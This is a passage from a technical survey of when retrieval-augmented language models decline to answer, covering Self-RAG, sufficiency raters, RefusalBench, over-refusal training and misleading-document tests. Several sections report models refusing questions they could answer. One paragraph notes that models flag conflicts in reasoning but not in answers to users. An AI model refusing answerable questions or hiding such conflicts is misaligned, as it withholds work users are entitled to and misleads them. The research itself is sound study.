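| At least one good document | 754 | 78.1 |
| Uncertain | 379 | 19.3 |
| All documents bad | 252 | 36.1 |

A system that answered only in the first group would have a coverage of 54% and a selective accuracy of 78%, compared with 54% accuracy when it answers everything. It would avoid about 467 of 632 wrong answers but lose about 164 of 753 right ones, more than a fifth. Under the scoring rule from the opening section, this raises the score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a third of the credit for a right one. Even a grader that mostly matches names can therefore be useful, at least for obscure subjects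 that a small model knows little about. Many of the lost right answers are in the last group, where the model ignored the documents and answered from memory. It got 73% of the questions about countries in that group right.

### Marks that the model writes itself

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) builds the check into the model that answers. The model writes special tokens, added to its vocabulary, alongside its answer. One kind of token calls for a search. A second labels a retrieved passage as relevant or irrelevant, and a third labels the sentence just written as fully, partially or not supported by the passage. A fourth rates the usefulness of the response from 1 to 5.

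To teach the model these marks, Asai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label between 4,000 and 20,000 examples of each kind. They trained a second model, the critic, to imitate those labels, and it agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most kinds. The critic then inserted marks into 150,000 training examples, and Llama 2 learned from these to write both the text and the marks, so the critic isn't needed after that.

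In use, the model reads each passage separately and writes a candidate sentence for each. The system then ranks the candidates by

p(sentence) + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness,

where p(sentence) is the probability the model gives to the sentence and each other term is the probability it gives to the best possible mark of that kind. Suppose two candidates are equally probable and equally useful. One has a relevance of 0.9 and a support of 0.5, and the other has 0.7 and 0.9. The second wins by 1.6 to 1.4, because its passage backs up what it states. An operator can change the weights without retraining, or discard every sentence that the model marks as unsupported.

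The support mark shows whether the passage entails the model's own answer. The relevance mark comes before the answer, but it shows only whether the passage gives useful information, not whether it gives enough to answer the question. As with Corrective RAG, the marks are used to pick the best answer, not to decide whether to give one, though a system could decline if no candidate is supported. On PopQA, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 54.9% of questions correctly, compared with 48.7% for a model trained on the same examples without marks or passages and then given documents when tested.

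The main drawback is that a model needs this training to learn the marks. When Yan and colleagues ran the procedure on an ordinary Llama 2 model, which had never learned them, accuracy on PopQA was 29.0%, well below plain retrieval. Corrective RAG works with any model because its grader is separate. Both remain common reference designs, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents them side by side.

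### Rating sufficiency directly

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define the property that relevance graders miss. A text gives sufficient context for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the text. A plausible answer is one that could answer the question, so the answer to a question about a birthplace must be a place. The text is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

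The definition allows a reader to combine several facts but not to guess at missing links. If the question is which country Ali lives in, and the only information in the text is that Ali lives in Paris, the text is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. An ambiguous question can also have sufficient context if the text separates the possible meanings and gives an answer for each.

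To apply this to many texts, Joren and colleagues have a language model rate them. They prompt it to list the intermediate questions, answer them one at a time, and then label the text as sufficient or insufficient. They compared several raters on 115 cases labelled by people, many of which had insufficient texts that mention the names in the question.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Needs the correct answer? |
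|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example | 93.0 | No |
| FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter rating model | 87.8 | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions only | 87.0 | No |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | 82.6 | Yes |
| Searching the text for the correct answer | 80.9 | Yes |

The best rater was wrong in 8 of the 115 cases. With so small a sample, its true accuracy could reasonably be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. The entailment model labelled few insufficient texts as sufficient, but it found only 73% of the sufficient texts, as expected from a stricter test. It misses texts that support a different answer from the official one, for instance because two people share a name.

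### Documents can make a model less willing to decline

Joren and colleagues then used the rater to study models released between May and August 2024. They took questions from FreshQA, whose questions are about facts that change over time, and from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions often require several facts. The supplied text was sufficient for 77% of the questions in FreshQA but for fewer than half in the other two.

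With documents, the models abstained less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from declining 84.1% of questions to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this is what documents are for, since many of them supply the answer. But Joren and colleagues also found that the models often answered wrongly when the text was insufficient, and they suggest that the presence of any text at all makes a model more confident. (The 52% is hard to reconcile with the paper's accuracy figures, which imply that Claude answered at least half of the questions in each set correctly when it had documents.)

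The 115 hand-labelled cases are cleaner evidence because they don't rely on the rater. The table shows percentages for the 63 questions with sufficient text and the 52 with insufficient text.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
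| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Suppose a program could perfectly detect when the text was insufficient and made each model decline in those cases. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it would remove 21 wrong answers and 5 right ones, which almost any operator would accept. For GPT-4o, it would remove 8 wrong answers and 12 right ones, so it would help only if avoiding one wrong answer matters more than keeping 1.5 right ones. Even a perfect check helps much less with a model that already chooses well when to answer.

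### Right answers from insufficient text

On the three larger sets, that program would lose even more correct answers. Joren and colleagues report that leading models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions whose text was insufficient. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o answered 61% of these questions correctly. Gemma 2, a weaker model, answered only 10% correctly on MuSiQue and 7% on FreshQA.

A model's answer can be marked correct even when the supplied text is rated insufficient. Some questions have only two possible answers, so a guess is often right. Some are ambiguous, and the model happens to choose the intended meaning. The rater also makes mistakes. And the model may already know the answer, which Joren and colleagues think is the main reason.

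But they still found many right answers after leaving out the questions that the model could answer closed-book. For some of these, the model needed both the text and its memory. One question is which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The text lists the film's actresses but not their television roles. If a model has memorized the roles but not the film's cast, it can answer only by combining the two sources. The table of four cases in the opening section doesn't cover such questions, because it treats the answer as being in the text or in memory.

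### Adding sufficiency to confidence

Insufficient text makes a right answer less likely but still possible, so Joren and colleagues consider both whether the text is sufficient and how confident the model is. For open models, they measure confidence with P(True), averaged over 20 sampled answers with five checks of each. That many queries would be expensive for commercial models, so they instead ask the model for its two most likely answers and a probability for each. A logistic regression combines confidence and the sufficiency label into one score, and the system abstains if the score is below a threshold.

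An invented example shows what the label does. Let c be the confidence and let s be 1 for sufficient text and 0 for insufficient text, and suppose the fitted formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −2 + 4c + s,

where p is the estimated probability of being right. With λ = 3, the system should answer when p is above 0.75, which means that the left-hand side is above 1.10. It then needs a confidence of at least 0.52 with sufficient text and 0.77 with insufficient text. Insufficient text raises the bar for answering, but a model that is confident enough can still clear it.

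Using the sufficiency label together with confidence improved selective accuracy by 2–10% over confidence alone at some levels of coverage. On HotpotQA, the gain was more than 10% for Gemma 2 when it answered only the questions with the highest scores, and more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. Gemma 2 showed no gain on MuSiQue, where the label's fitted weight was zero. The model got only 18% of those questions right, so low confidence already identified most of its errors.

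A more accurate label might produce larger gains. To save computation, the researchers used FLAMe in the selector instead of the more accurate Gemini rater. FLAMe can read only about 1,600 tokens at a time, so they cut each text into pieces and called it sufficient if any one piece was. This method can wrongly label a text insufficient when a question requires two facts that are in different pieces, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue contain many such questions.

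Joren and colleagues also tried to train a model to decline when the text was insufficient. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions and replaced the answer with "I don't know" for 400 of those with insufficient text. After training, the share of test questions the model declined fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and the share it answered wrongly rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Most of the training examples still had an answer as the target, and the 400 "I don't know" examples were too few to offset them. The labels also depended only on the text, not on whether Mistral could answer without it.

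### How well do recent models decline?

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested more than 30 models on questions or texts with deliberate flaws. They started from questions that leading models could answer from the supplied text, then had language models edit the question or the text using 176 instructions. The edits introduce six kinds of flaw: missing information, contradiction, ambiguity, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a question of opinion that facts can't settle. Each flaw comes in three strengths, of which the mildest should leave the question answerable and the other two should make the model decline. Four models had to approve every edit, and an expert who checked a sample agreed with 93% of the edits to single documents and 88% of those to sets of ten.

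Claude Sonnet 4 did best with one document, declining correctly in 73.0% of cases. With ten documents it scored 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%. These scores understate how often the models declined, because a refusal counts as correct only if the model also names the right flaw. A user may not mind if a model blames "missing information" when the actual flaw is a contradiction. The models scored 76–98% when information was missing from a single document, partly because they used missing information as a catch-all reason.

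The rates at which models declined for any reason are more informative. With one document, GPT-4o answered 4.3% of the questions it should have declined and declined 62.8% of those it should have answered. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 21.5% of the first group and declined 17.8% of the second. Claude models were in between, answering about 11% of the first group and declining 32–42% of the second. All the answerable questions had a mild flaw added, so models probably declined them more often than they would ordinary questions. With ten documents, models more often answered questions they should have declined, and Amazon's Nova Premier answered 53.7% of them.

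In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) used 54 questions about invented companies, products and people, each with a set of documents that contains the answer. They then removed the documents with the evidence and left the others, which often share keywords with the question. Six further questions have contradictory or cut-off evidence. Because everything is invented, a model can't know the answers from training, so the test isolates how well it judges the text. The table shows some of the English results in per cent.

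| Model | Correctly declined | Declined although the evidence was there |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.7 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5 | 93.3 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.3 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86.7 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3 | 22.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4 correctly declined two more questions than GPT-5, but it also declined 15 more that the documents answered. If it would have answered all 15 correctly, its extra caution is worthwhile only if avoiding one error is worth losing more than seven right answers. Llama 3.1 8B correctly declined fewer questions than GPT-5 and wrongly declined more, so a model that declines often isn't necessarily good at judging when it should. Claude's caution also varied by language, and in Japanese it declined only 14.8% of the answerable questions.

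Models also declined because of the search system rather than the question. When Itai and colleagues split long tables into pieces and shuffled the pieces, nearly all models failed to find the relevant entry and often declined even though it was there. Putting the pieces back in order before the model reads them would probably help more than a better rule for when to decline.

The test has only 114 questions, and the newest model tested, GPT-5, dates from August 2025. The invented names may make declining easier than it is in practice, because they can activate the unknown-name features that Ferrando and colleagues found. With a document about a famous person, the model would have to detect the missing fact without that signal.

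## What happens when the supplied text is irrelevant or misleading?

Supplied text can be irrelevant (it lacks the answer) or misleading (it supports a wrong one). Both make uncertainty methods less reliable, because the documents change the answers and probabilities that those methods measure. A relevance check should catch irrelevant text, but misleading text passes because it seems to answer the question.

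### Irrelevant documents and facts the model knows

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 7B on Chinese questions and Llama 3.1 8B on English ones, each answerable from a single document. They first had the models answer repeatedly without documents, to find out which questions the models knew and should therefore answer. They then supplied either ten irrelevant documents or nine irrelevant ones and one that held the answer. They chose irrelevant documents that resembled the question. For a question about when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended, for example, a passage might describe a bobsleigh event at the Games on 14 February.

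Without documents, Qwen declined none of the questions it should have answered. With ten irrelevant documents, it declined 35.5% of them. More seriously, its wrong answers rose from 21.7% to 50.0% of these questions, and its correct answers fell from 78.3% to 14.5%.

The researchers then compared several kinds of training. R-Tuning, which teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it has failed to answer correctly, raised over-refusal from 35.5% to 67.8%. In-context fine-tuning puts documents in the training prompts. One version used only irrelevant documents and trained the model to give the correct answer if it knew it and to say "I don't know" if it did not, which lowered over-refusal to 27.0%. Another version used only good documents and trained the model to always give the correct answer. The table gives percentages of all questions, calculated from the published rates.

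| Training | Ten irrelevant: right | Ten irrelevant: wrong | Ten irrelevant: declined | One good: right | One good: wrong | One good: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 53.0 | 36.3 | 86.3 | 13.7 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 8.3 | 20.0 | 71.7 | 79.3 | 13.7 | 7.0 |
| With irrelevant documents | 33.3 | 24.3 | 42.3 | 64.3 | 12.7 | 23.0 |
| With good documents | 40.0 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 82.7 | 17.3 | 0.0 |

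When every document was useless, training with irrelevant documents tripled the number of right answers and cut the number of wrong ones by more than half. But when one document held the answer, the trained model declined 23% of the questions and gave 22 fewer right answers per 100, with only one fewer wrong answer. It had never seen a useful document in training, so it had apparently learned to decide from memory alone whether to answer. At λ = 1, this training is worthwhile only if the search returns nothing but useless documents for more than about 29% of questions.

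The paper's measure of overall accuracy makes the loss look smaller because it gives credit for declining any question the model could not answer from memory, even when a document in the prompt contains the answer. Zhou and colleagues themselves advise caution about the refusal scores in that setting.

The model trained with good documents learned to ignore irrelevant ones. When given ten irrelevant documents, it got 40.0% of the questions right, the same share as the untrained model without documents. But it never declined to answer, so it got the other 60.0% wrong.

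### An instruction to use only the text

Many systems tell the model to answer only from the supplied documents. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested this with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt was "Answer the question based ONLY on the provided context", followed by an instruction to say "Not enough information" if the context fell short. Given three true but irrelevant passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. When asked to answer the same questions from its own knowledge, it got 83.7% right.

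For an assistant that handles general questions, this is a failure, because useless documents stopped the model from giving answers it could have given without them. But it is correct for a system meant to answer only from documents, like the law firm's in the opening section. An answer from memory about a contract may be out of date or refer to a different contract, and the user has no passage to check it against.

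When a search fails, such a system can also decline a question that the model could answer from memory. With the passages that the search normally returned, the model got 77.6% right and abstained on 12.2%. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" from memory, but "Not enough information" when the search didn't find the answer. The instructions differed between the two conditions, and the 147 runs cover only 37 distinct questions, mostly about famous subjects, so the exact rates are a poor guide to other systems. Documents should help much more with questions about obscure or private matters.

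The instruction also matters a lot when the text contradicts what the model knows. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before a question. When told to answer only from the document, five models followed the false sentence almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it in 6–71% of cases, depending on the model. An operator who wants the model to use its memory should therefore say so in the prompt, though some models will still often follow the text.

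### How documents distort uncertainty scores

If a system uses a confidence signal to decide when to abstain, that signal has to be reliable when the prompt contains documents. Zhou and colleagues tested this by measuring confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed with the most common one. They evaluated it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. For Llama, the score worsened from 0.127 without documents to 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones, and improved to 0.026 when one of the ten was good. For Qwen, the scores in the same three conditions were 0.250, 0.261 and 0.078.

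They describe these changes as changes in calibration, but the Brier score also improves when a model simply gets more answers right. Qwen got 86.3% right with a good document. A signal that always reported 86.3% would score 0.118, compared with 0.242 for the equivalent signal without documents, so most of Qwen's improvement could come from accuracy alone. The harm from irrelevant documents is more clearly about calibration. Qwen was right on 16.8% of the questions it answered with them, and always reporting 16.8% would have scored 0.140, much better than the actual 0.261. The model was highly overconfident. (Not every signal followed this pattern. With the simplest prompt for stated confidence, Llama scored better with ten irrelevant documents than with none.)

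Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested seven uncertainty scores on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B and found that adding any document, relevant or not, tended to lower them. One score roughly counts the different meanings among ten answers. For Mistral on PopQA, it fell from 4.18 without documents to 1.08 with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. The model may have given much the same reply each time, perhaps that the text did not mention the subject, so a low score does not show that it knew the answer.

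Soudani and colleagues propose five rules for how a model's uncertainty should change when a system gives it a document, assuming the document is true. Suppose a model is asked to name Manchester United's stadium. If it answers "Old Trafford" without the document but switches to "Wembley Stadium" after receiving one that names Old Trafford, its uncertainty should rise. The table compares the rules with the average score for Llama 2 on PopQA.

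| The model's answer | The document | Uncertainty should | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Supports it | Fall | 2.03 → 1.14 |
| Stays the same | Contradicts it | Rise | 2.09 → 1.27 |
| Changes from wrong to right | Supports the new answer | Fall | 4.73 → 1.11 |
| Changes from right to wrong | Contradicts the new answer | Rise | 2.56 → 1.41 |
| Stays the same | Is unrelated | Stay about the same | 2.27 → 2.22 |

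The uncertainty score here fell whenever a document was present. Such a score obeys the first and third rules without measuring anything useful, and it breaks the second and fourth. The fourth case is the most dangerous, because the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one while its uncertainty fell by almost half. If an operator set the threshold using closed-book tests, the system would accept too many of these errors once it had documents.

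As a partial remedy, the researchers multiply the uncertainty by

1.2 − (0.05a + 0.05b + 0.9c),

where a measures whether the answers with and without the document agree, b whether the document supports the first answer, and c whether it supports the second. Each runs from 0 to 1. If the answer stays the same and has full support, the factor is 0.2. If the model switches from a supported answer to an unsupported one, it is 1.15. On PopQA, this raised the AUROC of the meaning count from 0.62 to 0.72.

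Nearly all the weight is on c, so the correction mainly checks whether the document entails the final answer, and it depends on the document being true. If a false document leads the model to change its answer and fully supports the new one, the factor can be as low as 0.3, which makes the wrong answer look safer than before.

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, but *NOVA* (2026) reports related problems with stated confidence. When a prompt already contained a good passage, adding irrelevant ones raised the model's average confidence. Adding false passages left confidence about the same, but it no longer tracked whether the answers were right.

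### Comparing uncertainty with and without the documents

To reduce over-refusal, Zhou and colleagues measure the model's uncertainty twice, once without the documents and once with them. Their method has two stages:

1. If the uncertainty without documents is low, the system treats the question as one the model knows. It also looks at how much the documents change the uncertainty, to judge whether they supplied the answer.
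2. If neither the model nor the documents seem to hold the answer, the system applies an ordinary threshold and declines when uncertainty is too high.

Suppose uncertainty runs from 0 to 1. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.5 when the model reads the documents, that suggests they have confused a model that knew the answer, so the system should use the answer from memory. A fall from 0.6 to 0.1 suggests that the documents helped. If uncertainty stays at 0.6, the system probably has no good source and moves to the second stage.

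The researchers compared this with applying a single threshold to the model's uncertainty when it was given the documents, again using ten irrelevant ones. In the table, "appropriate" means either a right answer or an abstention on a question the model did not know. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Over-refusal, one threshold | Over-refusal, two stages | Appropriate, one threshold | Appropriate, two stages |
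|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 28.2 | 43.7 | 52.3 |
| With irrelevant documents | 46.2 | 17.6 | 67.3 | 72.9 |
| With good documents | 24.3 | 10.6 | 68.3 | 69.7 |

The two-stage method cut over-refusal by more than half in every row and increased appropriate responses by a smaller amount. Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. For the model without special training, the rates of over-refusal and wrong answers imply that it answered about 61% of the known questions correctly, but the F1 score of 0.24 for its answers is too low for that.

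The test also favours the method, because all the documents were irrelevant and falling back on memory was always the right choice. It therefore doesn't measure how often the system would discard a good document. The system also has to sample answers both with and without documents, which roughly doubles the work. Uncertainty can fall after the model reads almost any text, and a fluent false passage could lower it as much as a true one, so a fall is weak evidence that the text helped.

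### Text that supports a wrong answer

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested whether small models can tell missing evidence from false evidence. Each question came with five passages in one of four conditions:

- **Supportive:** all five places hold passages with the answer, repeated where necessary.
- **Degraded:** three places hold such passages, and two hold similar passages without the answer.
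- **Missing:** all five passages resemble the question but lack the answer.
- **Misleading:** one passage supports a wrong answer, and the other four lack the answer.

A program made the misleading passages by replacing the right answer with another of the same type. For a question about who sang a song, it changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer" and left the rest unchanged. The altered passage is on topic, seems sufficient and entails the answer "Anne Archer", so it passes every check described in the previous section.

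Setiawan compared five policies on Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The first gives no guidance on abstaining. The second tells the model to abstain if the text does not contain enough information, and the third also asks it to reason about this step by step. The fourth and fifth use the second policy's prompt and then ask the question again closed-book, meaning without the text. If the model is at least 50% confident in its closed-book answer, the fourth policy abstains when the two answers differ. The fifth abstains when a separate program finds that a passage contradicts the closed-book answer.

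| Policy | Answered, misleading text (%) | Answered, supportive text (%) | Right answers lost, supportive text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 58.2 | 91.7 | 0.2 |
| Told to abstain | 41.6 | 79.3 | 0.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 37.8 | 78.5 | 5.3 |
| Compare two answers | 13.3 | 33.4 | 49.8 |
| Check passages for contradiction | 14.0 | 54.7 | 31.0 |

(The last column counts only questions that the model got right under the second policy, so that policy's own figure is zero by definition.)

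Models told to abstain answered at most 1% of the questions when the text lacked the answer, but 41.6% when the text was misleading. Of the answers based on misleading text, 63% repeated the planted falsehood and only 3% were correct. Step-by-step reasoning barely helped, because the model reasoned about whether the text contained enough information to answer, and the misleading text did.

Comparing the model's answer with a second one, given without the supplied text, removed 68% of the answers based on misleading text but also 58% of those based on supportive text. Checking the passages for contradictions was more selective, removing 66% of the answers based on misleading text and 31% of those based on supportive text. Setiawan treats both policies as ways to diagnose the problem and does not recommend them for use.

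The models' memory was a poor check on the text, because without documents they correctly answered only 12% of the questions used in the misleading condition. When memory and text disagreed, the memory was often wrong. On HotpotQA, Phi-4-mini declined to answer 95% of the questions when it had no documents, which left almost no answers to compare with the text. The second pass lowered its rate of answering when given misleading text only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

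The test is also somewhat unfair to the first three policies. They tell the model to answer using only the supplied text, so a model that repeats the false answer is following its instructions. The low closed-book accuracy suggests that the model often lacked the knowledge to recognize the answer as false. The experiment shows that a prompt about missing information gives little protection against false information, but not that the models ignored something they knew.

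### Do stronger models resist false text?

Two studies of newer models come closer to testing that. Jeripity Venkata placed one false sentence before each of 450 PopQA questions and didn't tell the models which source to trust. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The models may not have known the answers to the more obscure questions, but four of the five models tested followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time even on the best-known subjects.

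The models followed the sentence less often when they had first answered without it in the same conversation, with Claude following it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. In that setting, they also stuck to well-known facts more often than to obscure ones. Following the text isn't always a mistake, since it may be newer than the model's training data, and the model may have no way to tell a correction from a falsehood.

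When a document contradicts what a model knows, the model could at least point out the disagreement. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models documents that contradicted facts the models had repeatedly stated correctly. The researchers used two existing test sets and added their own, with realistic false documents about psychology, economics and health. The models adopted the false answer in most cases on every set except one, whose claims were more obviously false.

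Only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict, and those that did were much more likely to keep the right answer. Gemini and two open models often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but not in their answers to the user. A system that reads the reasoning might therefore catch some errors that aren't apparent from the final answer.

In Fasolino's tests, the model often declined to answer when the text was false. A program altered names or numbers, or inserted a negation, in up to three of the retrieved passages. With all three altered, the model no longer correctly answered 72.0% of the questions it had previously got right. It abstained in 62.9% of runs and repeated a planted falsehood in 15.2%. The edits were crude (one placed the Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany"), which may have made the problem easier to notice. Across all the tests, 57.6% of the responses that repeated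 a false value also said there wasn't enough information. A test that checks only for such phrases would count these responses as abstentions, even though they give the user a false value.

### Searching again

Corrective RAG searches again when the first documents are poor, but this can't help if the question has no answer to find. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable ones ask about the future, some rest on a false premise, and some are ambiguous, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state.

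Across nine models, allowing up to ten searches raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the models abstained on fewer of the unanswerable questions, 47.7% instead of 54.7%. Much of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average rate for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, while their accuracy on answerable questions rose by about 13 points.

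As the limit for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 0 to 19 searches, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven, but its abstention rate on unanswerable questions kept falling. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions suggested that the question could not be answered. When all the relevant evidence suggested this, GPT-4o mini abstained 91.1% of the time, compared with 18.0% when all of it seemed to support an answer.

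Adding ten artificial documents per question that pointed out the problem raised abstention by only 3.6 points in six models, perhaps because the search engine ranked them too low. Prompts worked better. Telling the models that abstaining was a valid response raised abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9%. Showing examples of good abstentions raised abstention to 63.4%, with accuracy at 69.6%. If half the questions are unanswerable, either prompt prevents several wrong answers for each right answer it loses. If only one in ten is unanswerable, the first prompt loses about 1.4 right answers for each wrong answer it prevents on unanswerable questions.

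*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 27 models with retrieved text and found no significant link between a model's release date and how often it correctly declined to answer. Among the 20 open models, larger ones answered more questions correctly but were not significantly better at declining. With so few models, the study could have missed a moderate trend.

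## How can memory and supplied text be judged together?

A system that checks only the supplied text or only the model's memory withholds answers that are available from the other source. How much this matters depends on how often each of the four cases from the opening section occurs. *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) counts them for Llama 3 8B, with three Wikipedia passages per question. The table gives the counts as percentages of each question set.

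| Who holds the answer | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and text | 12.2 | 28.5 | 11.0 |
| Model only | 3.4 | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Text only | 52.3 | 29.9 | 42.3 |
| Neither | 32.1 | 26.3 | 42.0 |

On TriviaQA, a system that judged only the text would decline 41.5% of the questions, and the model could answer more than a third of those from memory. A system that judged only memory would decline 56.2%, although the passages contain the answers to more than half of those. Ignoring memory loses few answers on Natural Questions, but the loss grows as models can answer more from memory. The share of TriviaQA questions that could be answered only from memory was about 10% for Llama 2 7B and 18% for Llama 2 13B, and today's largest models can answer far more from memory than either.

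Several designs try to decline only in the bottom row. The question "'Do You Know Where You're Going To?' was the theme from which film?" can show how they differ. Its answer is *Mahogany*.

### Training on all four cases

This section's question comes from *UniKnow* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the latest version of one of the two papers the table of four cases is based on. *UniKnow* pairs every question with four texts and trains the model on the response it should give to each.

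| Text | In the example | Target if the model knows | Target if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A passage naming Mahogany | Mahogany | Mahogany |
| Conflicting | The same passage with "Topaz" in place of "Mahogany" | Topaz | Topaz |
| Wrongly retrieved | A passage about songs John Rzeznik wrote for another film | Mahogany | "unknown" |
| Random | A dictionary entry on Turkish currency | Mahogany | "unknown" |

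A language model wrote the replacement answers for the conflicting texts. The wrongly retrieved text is the search program's highest-ranked passage that doesn't contain the answer. Training used 4,000 examples made from 1,000 questions, half of them known to the model and half unknown. The target is "unknown" in a quarter of the examples.

The next table shows the percentage of the time Llama 3 8B gave the expected response, averaged over seven question sets. Knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT) is an older method that trains on similar texts but always uses an answer as the target.

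| Method | Memory and text conflict | Model only | Text only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 59.1 | 85.2 | 66.2 | 6.7 |
| Told when to say "unknown" | 50.6 | 73.0 | 59.4 | 46.1 |
| KAFT | 85.6 | 87.9 | 76.6 | 12.5 |
| Trained on all four cases | 87.8 | 67.1 | 77.4 | 74.6 |

The instruction alone made the model worse in the three cases where it should answer. The opening section gives a similar result for Llama 3 70B. Training on all four cases made the model far better at declining, and it used the text about as well as under KAFT. But in the "model only" column, its share of right answers was 21 points lower than under KAFT. The text is useless in both that column and the last one, so only an estimate of what the model remembers can separate the two. Other models had the same difficulty. Mistral 7B declined 91% of the questions it should have declined, but it answered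 only 53% of those it could have answered from memory.

Kim and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at recognising when they lack knowledge, but the figures for the trained Qwen2.5 models support this less clearly. The score for declining rose from 65% in the 3-billion-parameter version to 83% in the 7-billion-parameter version, while the score for answering from memory fell from 72% to 56%. The larger model may mostly just decline more often.

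The kind of useless text in the training data matters. When the researchers left out the wrongly retrieved passages and kept only random ones, Llama's wrong answers on TriviaQA rose from 12% to 26%, while its right answers hardly changed. Llama had probably learned to decline when the text was completely unrelated to the question, but failed searches rarely return text like that.

### The questions in between

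As in the earlier version, the researchers drop questions that the model gets right in one to six of ten attempts, because neither "answer" nor "decline" is the right target for every attempt.

The published counts imply that this removes a third of the 28,111 test questions for Llama 3 8B, since 17% count as known and 49% as unknown.

Some questions in the unknown group may not be truly unknown. KAFT almost never declines, so its 12.5% in the last column cannot be abstentions. That figure presumably reflects correct answers to questions that the original model had failed ten times in a row.

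Kim and colleagues also report scores for the complete test sets, with the in-between questions put back. These percentages for Natural Questions are calculated from their accuracy and reliability scores.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told when to say "unknown" | 42.0 | 26.8 | 31.2 |
| KAFT | 61.4 | 38.6 | 0.0 |
| Trained on all four cases | 54.0 | 18.4 | 27.6 |

Training on all four cases produces more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the instruction does. Compared with KAFT, it prevents about 2.7 wrong answers for each right answer it loses, so it scores higher whenever the penalty λ is above about 0.4. However, only half of the texts in this test contain an answer. A better search engine would find answers more often, leaving fewer errors to prevent. The scores also combine all the questions, so we cannot tell from them how the model handles borderline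 ones.

### Mixing three predictions

Developers have to repeat this training for every new model. Contrastive Decoding with Abstention (CDA), which Kim and colleagues propose in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, leaves the weights alone and changes how the system picks each token. At every step, the model processes three prompts:

1. the question alone
2. the question with the text
3. the question with the text and an instruction to reply "Unknown" if unsure

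Each prompt gives a score to every possible next token. CDA adds up the scores with weights that sum to one, where *m* stands for memory and *t* for text:

score = w_m × (prompt 1) + w_t × (prompt 2) + (1 − w_m − w_t) × (prompt 3)

The first two weights depend on how certain the model is about the next token, measured by entropy. The wording of a prompt affects entropy too, so CDA compares each real prompt with an empty one that has "[QUESTION]" and "[CONTEXT]" in place of the contents. If H is the entropy with the real prompt and H₀ with the empty one, the confidence r is the share of the uncertainty that the contents remove:

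r = max(H₀ − H, 0) / H₀

w_m = r_m² / (r_m + r_t) and w_t = r_t² / (r_m + r_t)

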